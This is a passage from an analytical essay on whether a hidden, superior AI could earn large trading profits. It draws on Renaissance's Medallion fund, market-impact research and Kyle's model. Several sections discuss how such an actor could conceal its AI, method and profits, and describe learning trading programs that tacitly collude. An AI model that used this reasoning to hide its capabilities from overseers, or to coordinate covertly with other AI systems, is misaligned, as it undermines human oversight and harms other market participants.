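### The returns and the $400 million that nobody made

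Bradford Cornell, an emeritus finance professor at UCLA, analysed the yearly figures from Zuckerman's book in a short December 2019 paper, *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* According to LeCompte's summary of the results in *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, the fund gained an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after fees from 1988 to 2018. Both figures allow for trading costs. Before fees, Medallion never had a losing year, and its worst result after the first two years was a gain of 31.5%. After fees, investors lost about 4% in 1989.

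The compound rate over the same period was 63.3%, lower than the average because uneven returns compound to less than steady ones. A fund that gains 100% one year and 20% the next has an average return of 60%, but it turns $100 into $240, the same as a steady 54.9% a year. Popular accounts often confuse the two measures, and *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) gives 66.1% as the compound rate.

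Cornell calculated that $100 growing at Medallion's returns before fees would have become $398.7 million in 31 years. An investor who knew in advance each month whether US shares or government debt would do better would have turned the same $100 into only $331,288. He also checked whether Medallion's returns were a reward for taking market risk. Investors usually earn extra for holding assets that fall when the whole market falls, but Medallion tended to do better when the market did worse, so standard theory would predict a return below that of government debt.

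No large investor could have earned the $398.7 million, or anything in proportion to it. If the fund had started with $20 million and kept all its profits, at the same returns it would have had about $80 trillion by the end of 2018, roughly the value of all the world's listed shares. Simons believed the method would fail if the fund grew too large, because big trades move prices against the trader. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, and the fund eventually began paying out its profits every year. It stayed near $10 billion from 2010 to 2018.

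At $10 billion, a 66% annual return produces a profit of $6.6 billion a year, or $66 billion over ten years. If the $10 billion compounded at 63.3% instead, it would grow to about $1.35 trillion in that time. Someone planning to pay for AI with a fund like Medallion should therefore expect a large and fairly steady income rather than compounding growth.

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, used the fund's size and trading profits, with a financing rate of 3%, to estimate a compound return of 32.6% a year before fees. Simons's own wealth grew by 25.6% a year over the 33 years to 2020. Guo and Liu conclude that Cornell's way of compounding is wrong. It does seem wrong for measuring what an owner could accumulate, but the yearly returns are still the better evidence of how well the fund forecasts prices.

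Those returns also help test Mercer's figure. Government debt paid about 3% over the period, and Medallion's yearly returns had a standard deviation of 31.7%, so its Sharpe ratio before fees was about 2. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) fits a model to the same returns and gets 2.7. If all bets were the same size, being right 50.75% of the time would mean a skill of 0.015 in Grinold's formula. A ratio between 2 and 2.7 would then require only about 18,000 to 32,000 independent bets a year. Medallion made far more trades than that, so either most of them overlapped heavily or the ratio understates how steady the fund was. Probably both are true, because the ratio counts an unusually good year as volatility.

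### The funds for outside clients

Renaissance also runs two much larger funds that accept outside money, Renaissance Institutional Equities and Renaissance Institutional Diversified Alpha. In 2018 they gained 8.5% and 3.2%. Whyte compares these figures with Medallion's 76%, which is a little unfair because the 76% is before fees. Medallion charges 5% of assets and then 44% of the profits, which would leave about 40%. The gap was smaller in 2016, when the outside funds made 21.5% and 10.7% and Medallion made 25% after fees, according to Rekenthaler (2017) in *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other*. In 2020, Medallion gained 76% while the outside funds had double-digit losses.

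The same firm runs all three funds, so comparing them is close to a natural experiment on fund size. The outside funds follow different strategies, presumably because Medallion's would not work with that much money. Cornell called their results "relatively mundane". Renaissance had a strong incentive to repeat Medallion's success with more capital, since it could have charged clients high fees, but it has not managed to in decades of trying.

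### What outsiders found out

An actor trading with superior AI might want to hide its method, the AI behind it, its identity or its profits. Renaissance kept only its method well hidden.

By 2019 outsiders had a general description of the method, but they could not trade on it. They also could not learn much from the shares that Renaissance lists in its quarterly public filings, because a list published every three months is of little use for copying trades that last a few days. Duprey suggests that ordinary investors study these lists, but he also reports that the firm cut its holding of the chip maker Nvidia by 84.5% in the last quarter of 2025 and then increased it by 190% in the next. Harvey said in January 2020 that it was "just a matter of time" before others worked out the algorithms, but nobody is known to have done so.

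Renaissance openly used computers and advanced mathematics, and recruited scientists for the purpose. A fund can now be equally open about using AI without causing alarm. Bridgewater, one of the largest hedge fund firms, has raised more than $5 billion for a fund in which machine learning makes most of the decisions, and that fund gained an unremarkable 11% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Renaissance's example doesn't show whether a firm could conceal how far ahead its AI was, because nobody outside Renaissance knows how advanced its techniques were for their time.

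Renaissance's ownership is on the public record. WhaleWisdom's *Renaissance Technologies LLC* lists the firm's two parent companies, with stakes of about 77% and 23%, and the funds it manages. But few people looked for this information. The host of a podcast from ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, said he had heard of Renaissance only by accident, when a friend went to work for a subsidiary.

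Outsiders had only a rough idea of how much money Medallion made. Rekenthaler, who had researched funds for almost thirty years, thought in December 2017 that it held $3.5 billion, about a third of the figure others give. The full series of yearly returns became public only with Zuckerman's book, when the fund was 31 years old. A single year's return would not have looked very strange, since Medallion's average after fees, 39.2%, would have come second on Fortune's list of hedge fund results for 2025, behind a fund that made 45.1%.

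Medallion's profits have since become harder to follow again. Duprey's article of June 2026 repeats the long-run averages and gives no result for 2024 or 2025. The outside funds' results still become public quickly. On November 11, 2026, Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reported that the equities fund was up 12.3% for the year to October and Diversified Alpha 22.4%. Clients of those funds receive regular results and can pass them on to journalists.

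The owners' spending was another clue for outsiders. Simons had an estimated $31.8 billion when he died. He and his wife had given more than $109 million to Democratic candidates and committees since 2015, and Mercer became a major donor to Donald Trump. Rekenthaler became curious about Medallion after reading a magazine profile of Simons that was mostly about his philanthropy.

### How 300 people kept a secret

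Renaissance has about 300 employees, 90 of them with doctorates, according to Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge*. The firm shares its method internally instead of telling each employee only a small part. "We make sure everyone knows what everyone else is doing," Simons said in 2010, and Duprey reports that every researcher works on the same shared code. Many people have therefore known enough to help a competitor.

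Contracts bind Renaissance's employees to secrecy, and the firm has gone to court to enforce its rights. Their financial stake in Medallion is probably a stronger protection. Renaissance removed the fund's remaining outside investors in 2005, and current and former employees now own nearly all of it, so they would all lose money if a rival copied the method and used up the profits. Harvey also points out that hedge funds usually leak ideas when staff change jobs, and that people at Renaissance had little reason to go anywhere else. The habit of silence was strong, and Zuckerman opens his book with somebody warning him that no one would talk.

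Closing the fund also helped because a fund with no outside clients doesn't have to explain a bad month to anyone or describe its methods to raise money.

### The employees who left

The arrangement failed at least once. Two researchers, Alexey Belopolsky and Pavel Volfbeyn, left in 2003 for Millennium, a large hedge fund firm. Renaissance sued, alleging that they had used its secret algorithms to build an automated trading system for their new employer. Cravath's *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), by the law firm that represented Renaissance, records that Millennium paid $20 million in 2007 and fired both men, who reached a confidential settlement of their own the following year. (Jane Street later sued Millennium over a similar departure and settled in 2024, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street and Millennium settle dispute over alleged trading strategy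 theft*.)

The damage seems to have been small. Medallion's best years came after the two men left, and $20 million is about a day's profit for a fund that makes $6.6 billion a year. The lawsuit did make a little more information public, since a firm has to tell a court roughly what it believes someone stole. In this case it was "statistical arbitrage", or trading on small, temporary departures from the usual relationships between many share prices.

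### The tax dispute

Governments learned much more than competitors did. After Bernard Madoff's fraud was exposed in 2008 (Renaissance's staff had earlier had doubts about him), the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the share markets, also studied Renaissance. "They did study us. Of course, they didn't find anything," Simons said later.

A Senate subcommittee went further in 2014, when it investigated the firm's use of basket options. Banks traded thousands of shares on Renaissance's instructions and sold Medallion an option whose value followed the whole basket. Fox Business' *James Simons, Robert Mercer, others at Renaissance to pay* explains that the options let the fund borrow huge sums. They also let its investors report profits from short trades as long-term gains, which the US taxes at a lower rate. The subcommittee found that options from Deutsche Bank and Barclays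 had covered about $34 billion of income and reduced the tax rate on it by as much as 20 percentage points. It estimated that up to $6.8 billion in tax might be owed.

Renaissance's executives said the options were lawful and that they had other reasons for using them. They settled with the Internal Revenue Service in 2021 after years of dispute. Simons and six other current or former board members agreed to pay all the extra tax with interest and penalties, while the other investors agreed to pay 80% of it with interest, according to Accounting Today's *Hedge fund founder to pay IRS billions in back taxes*. Simons paid a further $670 million over a separate tax on dividends. The total may have reached $7 billion.

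So the Senate and the tax authority found out how much Medallion earned, which banks it used and how it borrowed. They did not publish how it chose which shares to buy and sell, and they hardly needed to know that for a tax dispute. The dispute is also some of the best evidence that the returns are real. Medallion's owners received their profits in cash and paid billions in tax on them, unlike Madoff's investors, whose profits existed only on paper. Without this evidence, the figures in Zuckerman's book would rest largely on what people at the firm told him.

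### How far the precedent reaches

Luck is not a serious explanation for Medallion's returns, even allowing for the thousands of other funds, many of which failed. Economists have had good reason to doubt managers who seem to beat the market since Michael Jensen's 1968 study of 115 of them. Institutional Investor's *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend* traces the modern view that managers can't beat the market consistently to that study. But if 10,000 managers had no skill, the luckiest would typically end up about four standard errors above zero, and a Sharpe ratio of 2 over 31 years is about eleven standard errors above zero.

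The objection is stronger against a different conclusion, that anyone with better technology can expect similar results. Many well-funded firms hired mathematicians and bought fast computers, but Whyte's interviewees could not name another quantitative fund that had done as well for as long. A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that the better comparison was with trading firms such as Hudson River Trading, which need little capital and spend heavily on staff, computers and data. If he is right, Medallion is less unusual than it seems, and firms that publish even less may have other very profitable secrets.

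Rivals knew for decades that Renaissance had a valuable secret and tried to find it, but they failed. This is encouraging for someone who wants to hide a superior AI, and Mollick's prediction requires only this degree of secrecy.

But Renaissance never had to hide that it was profitable. It could let the press call its founder a genius and fight the tax authority publicly for years. It also grew slowly. Twelve years passed between Simons leaving the university and the fund's first excellent year, and other traders had time to get used to a strange firm on Long Island that always seemed to win. A new firm that made $6.6 billion in its first year would attract more questions.

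Medallion's secret was also easier to keep than a hidden superhuman AI would be. An employee who disclosed the fund's method would have harmed themselves and their colleagues for the benefit of another hedge fund. If a lab were hiding such an AI, an employee might believe that the public had a right to know about it, and a share of the profits would be a weaker reason to stay silent.

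## How trade size limits profit

Medallion stayed near $10 billion because bigger trades would have moved prices too far against it, and better forecasts do not remove this problem. Buying a large amount of a share raises its price before the purchase is complete, and selling a large amount lowers it. This effect, called market impact, grows with the size of the trade, so every strategy has a capacity, a size beyond which more capital adds no profit.

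A trader who wants to buy $10 million of a company's shares will rarely find that much on offer near the current price. Traders usually split the purchase into hundreds of small orders and send them over several hours or days, as new sellers appear. Researchers call such a series a metaorder because all of its orders come from a single decision.

### The square-root law

The average impact of a metaorder follows a simple formula:

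I = Yσ√(Q/V)

I is the percentage by which the price moves, in the direction of the trade, between the start and end of the metaorder. Q is the size of the metaorder, and V is the asset's total daily trading volume. σ is the asset's daily volatility, and Y is a constant that is usually near 1.

If a share has a daily volatility of 2% and a daily volume of $1 billion, and Y is 1, then buying $10 million of it, or 1% of the volume, raises the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. Buying $40 million raises it by 0.4%, so a trade four times as large moves the price only twice as far. Small trades therefore move the price a lot for their size. A purchase of $100,000, only 0.01% of the day's volume, still raises the price by 0.02% on average.

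The formula does not include the time a trader takes. As Bouchaud (2024) explains in *The Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, buying the same amount in an hour or over a whole day moves the price about equally, and the number of small orders the purchase is split into hardly matters either. This holds only if the participation rate, the trader's share of all trading in the asset during that time, is not too high.

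Many economists would have expected price impact to grow in direct proportion to trade size, as it does in a classic model by Albert Kyle. One explanation for why it grows with the square root of size instead is that few people are waiting to sell near the current price, because most who would accept it have already sold. If a share costs $50, hardly anyone who has not yet sent an order would sell at $50.01, but more would at $50.10, and more again at $50.20. If the number of these potential sellers at each price grows in proportion to its distance from the current price, a buyer must purchase four times as many shares to move the price twice as far.

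Bouchaud helped to develop this theory but thinks newer data may require some changes to it. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, derives the law differently, from the fact that price movements are close to random. The law is much better established than any explanation of it, so it may not hold for a trader unlike any in the data.

### Measurements in Tokyo and New York

The best evidence comes from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which gave researchers a record of every order from January 2012 to November 2019, with codes that distinguished trading desks. Earlier studies had mostly relied on data from individual hedge funds, whose trades might not be typical. In *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, Sato and Kanazawa (2024) used the Tokyo records to study every stock with more than 100,000 metaorders.

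They treated consecutive purchases, or consecutive sales, by the same desk as one metaorder. For each metaorder, they added up the sizes of the trades and measured how far the price had moved. To compare busy shares with quiet ones, they divided each metaorder's size by the share's daily volume and each price change by its daily volatility. They then estimated the exponent of Q in the formula for impact. An exponent of 1 would mean that impact is proportional to size, and 0.5 would mean that it is proportional to the square root of size.

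The average exponent was 0.489 across 2,299 sets of data, each covering one share before or after an upgrade of the exchange's computers in 2015. When Sato and Kanazawa applied their method to a simulated market in which the true exponent was exactly 0.5, the average was also 0.489, so the small shortfall probably comes from the method. The exponent varied between shares by nearly the same amount in the real and simulated data (0.071 and 0.062), which suggests that any real differences between companies are small.

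The result for individual traders is more relevant to a hidden AI. Among 1,293 busy desks the average exponent was 0.493, and the differences between desks were again about as large as chance would produce. These desks must have used many different strategies, and some presumably forecast prices much better than others. The constant Y varied more, averaging 0.842 when Sato and Kanazawa grouped the data by share and 1.501 when they grouped it by desk.

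The US evidence from 2026 is much thinner. In *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, Vasaikar (2026) examined Apple shares on Nasdaq. Because the public data do not identify traders, he looked for periods of at least a minute in which buyers or sellers clearly dominated and treated each one as a metaorder. From 1,012 of these he estimated an exponent of 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.32 to 0.66. The interval excludes proportional impact but is too wide to distinguish a square root from an exponent of 0.6, for example.

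Vasaikar estimated Y at 0.69. Reconstructed metaorders like his usually include other traders' orders, which roughly doubles the estimate, so he also gives a corrected value of 0.34. Another weakness of his method is that prices tend to rise whenever buyers dominate, whether or not one of them is a single large trader. The study shows that Apple fits the pattern found elsewhere, but most of the evidence for that pattern comes from Tokyo.

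### Whether better forecasts cost more to trade on

Buying might raise a price in two ways. Other traders may suspect that the buyer knows something and ask for more, or the buyer may use up the shares on offer at the current price. If suspicion were the main cause, a superior AI might pay much more than an ordinary investor for a trade of the same size.

Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025) tested this with the Tokyo data in *The "double" square-root law*. They shuffled the codes identifying traders, so that orders from unrelated people formed artificial metaorders with no shared decision or forecast behind them. These had almost the same impact as the real ones. Maitrier and colleagues concluded that impact is mainly mechanical, meaning it comes from the orders themselves and hardly depends on what the traders know.

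Other traders do not seem to charge well-informed buyers much more on average, which helps a trader with a secret edge. But an average over thousands of ordinary traders is weak evidence about one exceptional trader. If rivals learned to recognise the orders of a trader who was nearly always right, they could move their prices as soon as those orders appeared. In Bonart's theory, too, price impact depends partly on how much the trader knows.

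### Why dividing a trade does not help

An owner would not trade more cheaply by spreading the purchases over many funds or brokers, because they would all push up the same price. For the share in the example, the expected impact of a $1 million purchase on its own is only 0.063%, compared with 0.2% for a $10 million purchase. But ten funds that each bought $1 million would together move the price about as much as one fund that bought $10 million.

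*Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied how the impacts of simultaneous metaorders combine, using about 7.7 million metaorders from institutional investors in US shares between 2007 and 2010. It compared two possibilities. The price might respond to each metaorder separately, so that the ten impacts of 0.063% would add up to 0.63%. Or it might respond to the net order flow (all buying minus all selling), so that ten purchases of $1 million would have the same impact as one of $10 million.

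The second possibility fitted the data best, so the ten funds pay what one large fund would pay, because sellers do not know who is buying and react only to the total. But the formula explained just 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes, so it can be right on average and still be a poor guide to how a share's price will change on a particular day.

Net order flow also explains how a trader can have a predictable impact while hundreds of others are trading. If the others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, their effects on the price mostly cancel out. But if traders tend to buy the same shares on the same days, each pays a higher price because of the others' purchases. Bucci and colleagues estimated a correlation of only about 0.025 between the directions of different fund managers' trades. The correlation might be much higher among several labs with similar AI systems, because their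 systems would find many of the same pricing errors.

### The most profitable size

The square-root law makes it possible to calculate how much a given forecast can earn. Suppose a trader expects a share to return α more than its risk would justify. The first order goes through at roughly the original price, and the last at a price that is higher by I. In between, the price rises with the square root of the amount bought so far. The average of √x between 0 and 1 is 2/3, so the trader pays an average of two thirds of the final impact on each dollar:

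profit = Q × (α − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V))

A larger Q earns α on more money but raises the cost per dollar. The profit is greatest when one more dollar of the share would add nothing, which happens when Yσ√(Q/V) = α. This gives

Q* = V(α/Yσ)²

and a maximum profit of

Q*α/3 = Vα³/(3Y²σ²).

A trade of this size pushes the price up by the full α, which eliminates the pricing error. Impact costs take two thirds of the profit the trader would have made from the forecast without them.

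Suppose again that V is $1 billion, σ is 2% and Y is 1, and let α be 0.2%. The best trade is then $10 million, or 1% of the daily volume, and the profit is about $6,700. A trader who can do this in 1,000 such stocks on 250 days a year makes about $1.7 billion. That takes $10 billion of positions, although some of the money can be borrowed. With half as much in each stock, the trader would still make 79% of the maximum profit, because each additional dollar traded adds less profit than the one before.

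Profit is proportional to the cube of α. If α doubles to 0.4%, the most profitable trade is four times as large, at 4% of daily volume, and the yearly profit is eight times as large, at about $13 billion. A superior AI therefore has a large advantage over a good one, since one forecast of 0.4% earns as much as eight of 0.2%.

The calculation becomes unreliable for very strong forecasts. Bucci and colleagues found that the square-root formula fitted well when a metaorder was between about 0.1% and 10% of the day's volume. Above 10%, impact seemed to level off or even fall, probably because investors buy more when the price happens to drop and stop when it rises. The most profitable trade reaches 10% of volume when α is about 0.63%, at which point profit in the example is about $53 billion a year. A superhuman AI might earn more, but there is little evidence about what trades above that size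 would cost if it made them every day.

Even an α of 0.2% is a demanding assumption. If the share typically moves 2% a day, up or down, the trader has to be right 55% of the time. With Medallion's reported accuracy of 50.75%, the same calculation gives only about $5.6 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what the fund really made, so a hit rate alone is a poor guide to how much a trader can earn. Medallion presumably traded more when its forecasts were stronger, and dealt in many assets several times a day. It may also have left orders waiting at the exchange for others to trade against, which is often cheaper than buying immediately.

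### What the calculation leaves out

The most important omission from this estimate is the cost of selling the shares. If the price has returned to where it would have been without the purchase, selling costs as much as buying did. The size of the most profitable trade then falls to a quarter, and so does the profit, from $1.7 billion to about $420 million. The true cost is often lower, because a trader can hold the shares until a new forecast gives a reason to sell them anyway.

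Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices also reduce the profit. If they total 0.02% of each trade, α falls from 0.2% to 0.18%, a drop of a tenth. Because the profit is proportional to α cubed, it falls by 27%.

Many forecasts are useful only for a short time. Buying 1% of a day's volume is easy over a whole day, but if the price will correct itself within half an hour, the trader needs about 13% of all trading during that time. The price may also start to move before the trader has finished buying. The short window lowers the profit from each trade, though a trader whose forecasts last only half an hour can make several trades a day.

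Correlation between a trader's own bets makes its profits less steady without changing their expected total, but correlation between its forecasts and other traders' forecasts lowers its expected profit. Suppose that two equally good AIs find the same errors and trade at the same time, each choosing the most profitable trade size given the other's trades. Together they make 86% of what one would have made alone, or 43% each. Ten such AIs would make only 29% in total. The total falls because each AI ignores the costs that its trades impose on the others. A hidden AI would therefore earn far more as the only system of its kind than as one of several.

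Profit is proportional to 1/Y², so using the Tokyo average for trading desks, 1.501, would reduce the $1.7 billion to about $740 million, while using Vasaikar's corrected figure for Apple would raise it to about $14 billion. Because Y is so uncertain, the calculation gives only a rough scale for the profit.

### How much trading there is

The example assumes $1 trillion of trading a day. US share trading averaged roughly $600 billion a day in 2024 and considerably more in 2025. Few companies have $1 billion of daily trading in their shares, but profit is proportional to V, so only the total matters as long as α and σ are the same for every company. At the 2024 volume, the yearly profit would be about $1 billion.

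Other markets are larger. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, counted $9.6 trillion of currency trading a day in April 2025. Only about $3 trillion of this was spot trading, the ordinary exchange of one currency for another. Much of the rest was swaps, in which two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later. Trading in US government bonds came to around $900 billion a day in 2024. The main futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is worth $50 times the index, or $300,000 when the index is at 6,000. Traders buy and sell well over a million of these contracts on a normal day.

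The maximum profit depends on a market's volatility as well as its size, and most currencies and bonds move much less than shares. An equally accurate forecaster has a smaller α in a calmer market, though impact is smaller there too. If α is always a tenth of σ, as in the example, the maximum profit is proportional to Vσ. The table below uses round figures for volatility and ignores the cost of selling.

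| Market | Daily turnover | Assumed daily volatility | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | $600 billion | 2% | $1.0 billion |
| Spot currencies | $3 trillion | 0.5% | $1.25 billion |
| US government bonds | $900 billion | 0.4% | $0.3 billion |
| S&P 500 futures | $300 billion | 1% | $0.25 billion |

The total is about $2.8 billion a year, so currencies add less than their enormous turnover suggests. Profits from currencies would also be less steady than profits from shares, because most of the trading involves a handful of currencies and so offers far fewer separate bets. The evidence for the square-root law is weaker outside the share markets, although Bouchaud reports that it seems to hold in a wide variety of markets.

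### What trading firms earn

The most successful trading firms make much more than these sums. Jane Street had a record $16.1 billion of net trading revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美量化巨头被曝，单月巨亏150亿美元* (2026). Net trading revenue is a firm's trading gains minus its trading losses, before it pays its staff. In the second quarter, Hudson River Trading had revenue of $11.4 billion and a net profit of $7.4 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility*. Citadel Securities had net income of $3.3 billion in the same quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue*.

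These were unusually good months. The war in Iran and worries about AI made prices swing widely, and Citadel Securities had more than three times the revenue of a year earlier. One possible reason is that, under the formula, a trader whose α stays at the same fraction of σ can make four times as much when volatility and turnover both double.

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, its first monthly loss in roughly a decade. eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone* cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that up to $7 billion of this came from its stake in Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund. Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion in the fund, and the stake had grown to $10 billion. The Journal attributed the remaining $8 billion of the loss to Jane Street reducing its risk in other AI shares. *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down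 month in a decade* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026) also mentions bad bets on Asian shares.

Even after this loss, Jane Street's revenue exceeded $40 billion, but reports disagree about the period. 凤凰网 gives it as the total for the past twelve months. Doherty and colleagues give it as the revenue so far in 2026, already more than the $39.6 billion for all of 2025. Sen (2026), in *Jane Street took $15 billion hit in July tied to Situational Awareness*, also says "year to date". The year-to-date version is almost certainly right, and the twelve-month version probably comes from misreading the phrase "in the year to Friday", which eFinancialCareers uses.

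The calendar-year figure implies that, if the July loss counts in full against revenue, Jane Street made about $39 billion in April to June and the first half of August combined, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Rising investment values probably explain a good part of this. The July loss brought its stake in Situational Awareness back to its value at the start of the year, so the stake must have gained up to $7 billion in the first half of the year.

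Such revenue does not measure forecasting skill. Sen reported that Jane Street's first quarter benefited from its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, as well as from computer-driven positions held for minutes to days. Bloomberg's *Jane Street Snatches Wall Street Crown With Record-Breaking Haul* (2026) likewise attributes part of the 2025 record to private companies whose value had risen. An investor can make such gains by taking a large risk at the right time, and the July loss showed how quickly they can disappear. Turner Batty, a Jane Street partner, told staff after that loss that the firm's short-term trading seemed "more profitable than ever".

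Much of the short-term revenue is payment for market making, in which a firm takes on shares it may not be able to resell at once. Virtu Financial, which publishes more than its private rivals because it is publicly listed, earned 85% of its second-quarter revenue this way, according to Chmiel (2026), in *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*. The reported figures for Jane Street include no such breakdown. Even a breakdown would not easily separate prediction from market making, because a market maker has to forecast prices over the next few seconds or minutes to avoid selling just before they rise.

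The share that comes from prediction is therefore unknown, but even a small share could be worth a lot. If it was a fifth of Jane Street's revenue in the first quarter, the firm made $3.2 billion from prediction in three months, nearly twice what the trader in the example makes in a year. A new firm could not expect to match this with forecasts alone. Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities already correct many of the pricing errors it would look for, and they have the fast connections and capital to trade thousands of assets at once. Hedgeweek reported that Hudson River Trading has about $20 billion of trading capital.

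## How trading reveals what the trader knows

Anyone who buys a share because it is underpriced pushes its price towards its true value, and everyone else can see the price. The orders that earn the profit therefore reveal part of the forecast behind them. In the standard economic model of this problem, one round of trading reveals half of the information in that forecast.

### Kyle's model

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models a market with three kinds of participant. An informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders place orders that have nothing to do with the share's value. Market makers see only the total order, so they cannot tell which part of it comes from the informed trader. Kyle calls the informed trader an insider, but the mathematics is the same for someone who has a better forecast.

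Everybody trades once:

1. Chance sets the share's eventual value, v. It follows a normal distribution around the current price, p₀, with variance Σ₀.
2. The informed trader learns v and orders x shares (a negative number means selling). At the same moment the noise traders order u shares between them. On average u is zero, its standard deviation is σᵤ, and the informed trader does not know it in advance.
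3. The market makers see x + u and set the price at their best estimate of v. Competition prevents them from charging more, so on average they break even.

Suppose the market makers raise the price by λ dollars for each share of net buying. The informed trader then expects to pay p₀ + λx per share, for a profit of (v − p₀ − λx)x. The profit is greatest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), half the quantity that would push the price all the way to v. The market makers know that the informed trader reasons like this, and they choose λ so that the price is right on average. Only one pair of linear rules is consistent with both sides' reasoning:

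x = β(v − p₀), with β = σᵤ/√Σ₀

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), with λ = √Σ₀/(2σᵤ)

The informed trader's expected profit is ½σᵤ√Σ₀.

For a $50 share with √Σ₀ = $2 and σᵤ = 100,000 shares, β is 50,000 shares per dollar and λ is $0.00001, so net buying of 100,000 shares raises the price by $1. If the share is really worth $52, the informed trader buys 100,000 shares and, on average, pays $51 each and makes $100,000, which is also the average profit over all possible values of v. The profit in a single round depends heavily on what the noise traders do. If they sell 100,000 shares, the total order is zero, the price stays at $50 and the informed trader makes $200,000. If they buy 100,000, the price rises to $52 and the informed trader makes nothing.

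After the trade, the variance of v, as the market makers see it, is Σ₀/2, so their typical error has shrunk from $2 to about $1.41.

Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage. If σᵤ were close to zero, almost any order would have to come from the informed trader, and the price would jump before that trader could make much profit. The informed trader's whole profit comes from the noise traders, since the market makers break even. In the example, the noise traders lose an average of $100,000 a round because their own orders move the price against them. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader orders and earns twice as much, and the price reveals exactly as much as before. So a forecast, however good, earns little in a share that hardly anyone else trades.

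In Kyle's model, price impact is proportional to order size, which does not fit the square-root law. But the model accounts for market makers adapting to a better-informed trader, and the profit calculation based on that law does not. If √Σ₀ doubles, the market makers double λ, and the informed trader earns only twice as much instead of eight times.

### Trading gradually

Kyle also modeled an informed trader who can trade many times during a day. The trader then buys a little at a time, because a large early order would reveal information that is still useful later. As trading becomes continuous, the expected profit rises to σᵤ√Σ₀, or $200,000 in the example. By the end of the day the price has reached v, so it reflects everything the informed trader knew.

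Nobody could see this from the price alone, because its volatility is the same all day and it shows no trend to someone who doesn't know v. The informed trader trades little compared with the noise traders, but it determines the final price because its orders keep pushing in the same direction while theirs mostly cancel out.

### Competitors with the same information

A trader benefits from buying slowly only if nobody else has the same information. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) puts several equally informed traders into Kyle's market. Each trades quickly for fear that the others will move the price first. As trading becomes continuous, the price immediately reflects all their information, so they make no profit.

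The effect is much milder if they can trade only once. In the example, two equally informed traders would make about $94,000 between them, and ten would make about $57,000, or $5,700 each. Real markets allow many rounds, so the result for repeated trading is probably the better guide.

This result applies only when the traders have the same information. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) reviews later models in which each trader has a somewhat different estimate of the share's value. These traders may trade cautiously and wait for the others to reveal what they know. Two labs with nearly identical AI systems would therefore compete away their profits quickly, while labs whose systems noticed different things could each keep earning for longer.

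### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Holden and Subrahmanyam assumed that every trader works out its best strategy. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced the informed traders in a similar market with programs that learn by trial and error, and got a very different result.

The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimated profits for every order it could place in every situation. It usually picks the order with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another, and updates its table after each result. The programs could not communicate, and each tried to increase only its own profit. Dou and colleagues measured their profits on a scale where 0 is what traders would earn by competing and 1 is what they would earn as a perfect cartel. In markets with many investors who ignore information about value, the programs'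 average score over 1,000 simulations was between 0 and 1 at every level of noise trading tested.

The programs reached these profits in two ways. When there was little noise trading, a large price movement was good evidence that one of them had traded too much. They learned to respond by all trading aggressively for a while, which reduced everyone's profits and made restraint worthwhile. When there was a lot of noise trading, they learned to trade cautiously because of what Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". A program that traded aggressively and had bad luck underestimated that strategy and rarely tried it again, so it never corrected the mistake.

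If several labs traded with learning systems like these, competition might reduce their profits less than Holden and Subrahmanyam's model implies. But the simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle. At one round a second during US trading hours, even 20 million rounds would take more than three years, though a firm could do much of the training in simulation. All the programs also used the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues argue that no trader would want a better algorithm, because the others would follow and everybody's profits would shrink. That argument is weak when applied to the owner of a secret AI, who expects that the others can't follow. Such an owner could profit in a market full of programs that trade cautiously, because they leave pricing errors uncorrected.

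Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling behaviour "collusion" when it involves no agreement or intent. He has a point, and the word could matter in court, but it doesn't affect how much the programs earn or how much the price reveals.

Language models behave differently from Q-learning programs. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had both decide when to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where the best choice depends partly on what other investors do. Their shorter article, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that the Q-learning programs coordinated closely, while the language models made varied and unpredictable choices. This is only indirect evidence about trading, because withdrawing from a fund is quite unlike deciding how hard to trade on a forecast.

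Two other results suggest that the outcome depends on which systems are competing. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) describes a game in which a small DeepSeek language model and a Q-learning program set prices as rival sellers. The language model tried to establish a high price that would benefit both, but the program didn't respond, and they never reached lasting cooperation. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews simulated auctions in which language models acting as sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, and some models were more inclined to collude than others. An owner therefore could not count on rival AI systems to compete less aggressively.

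### When others can see past trades

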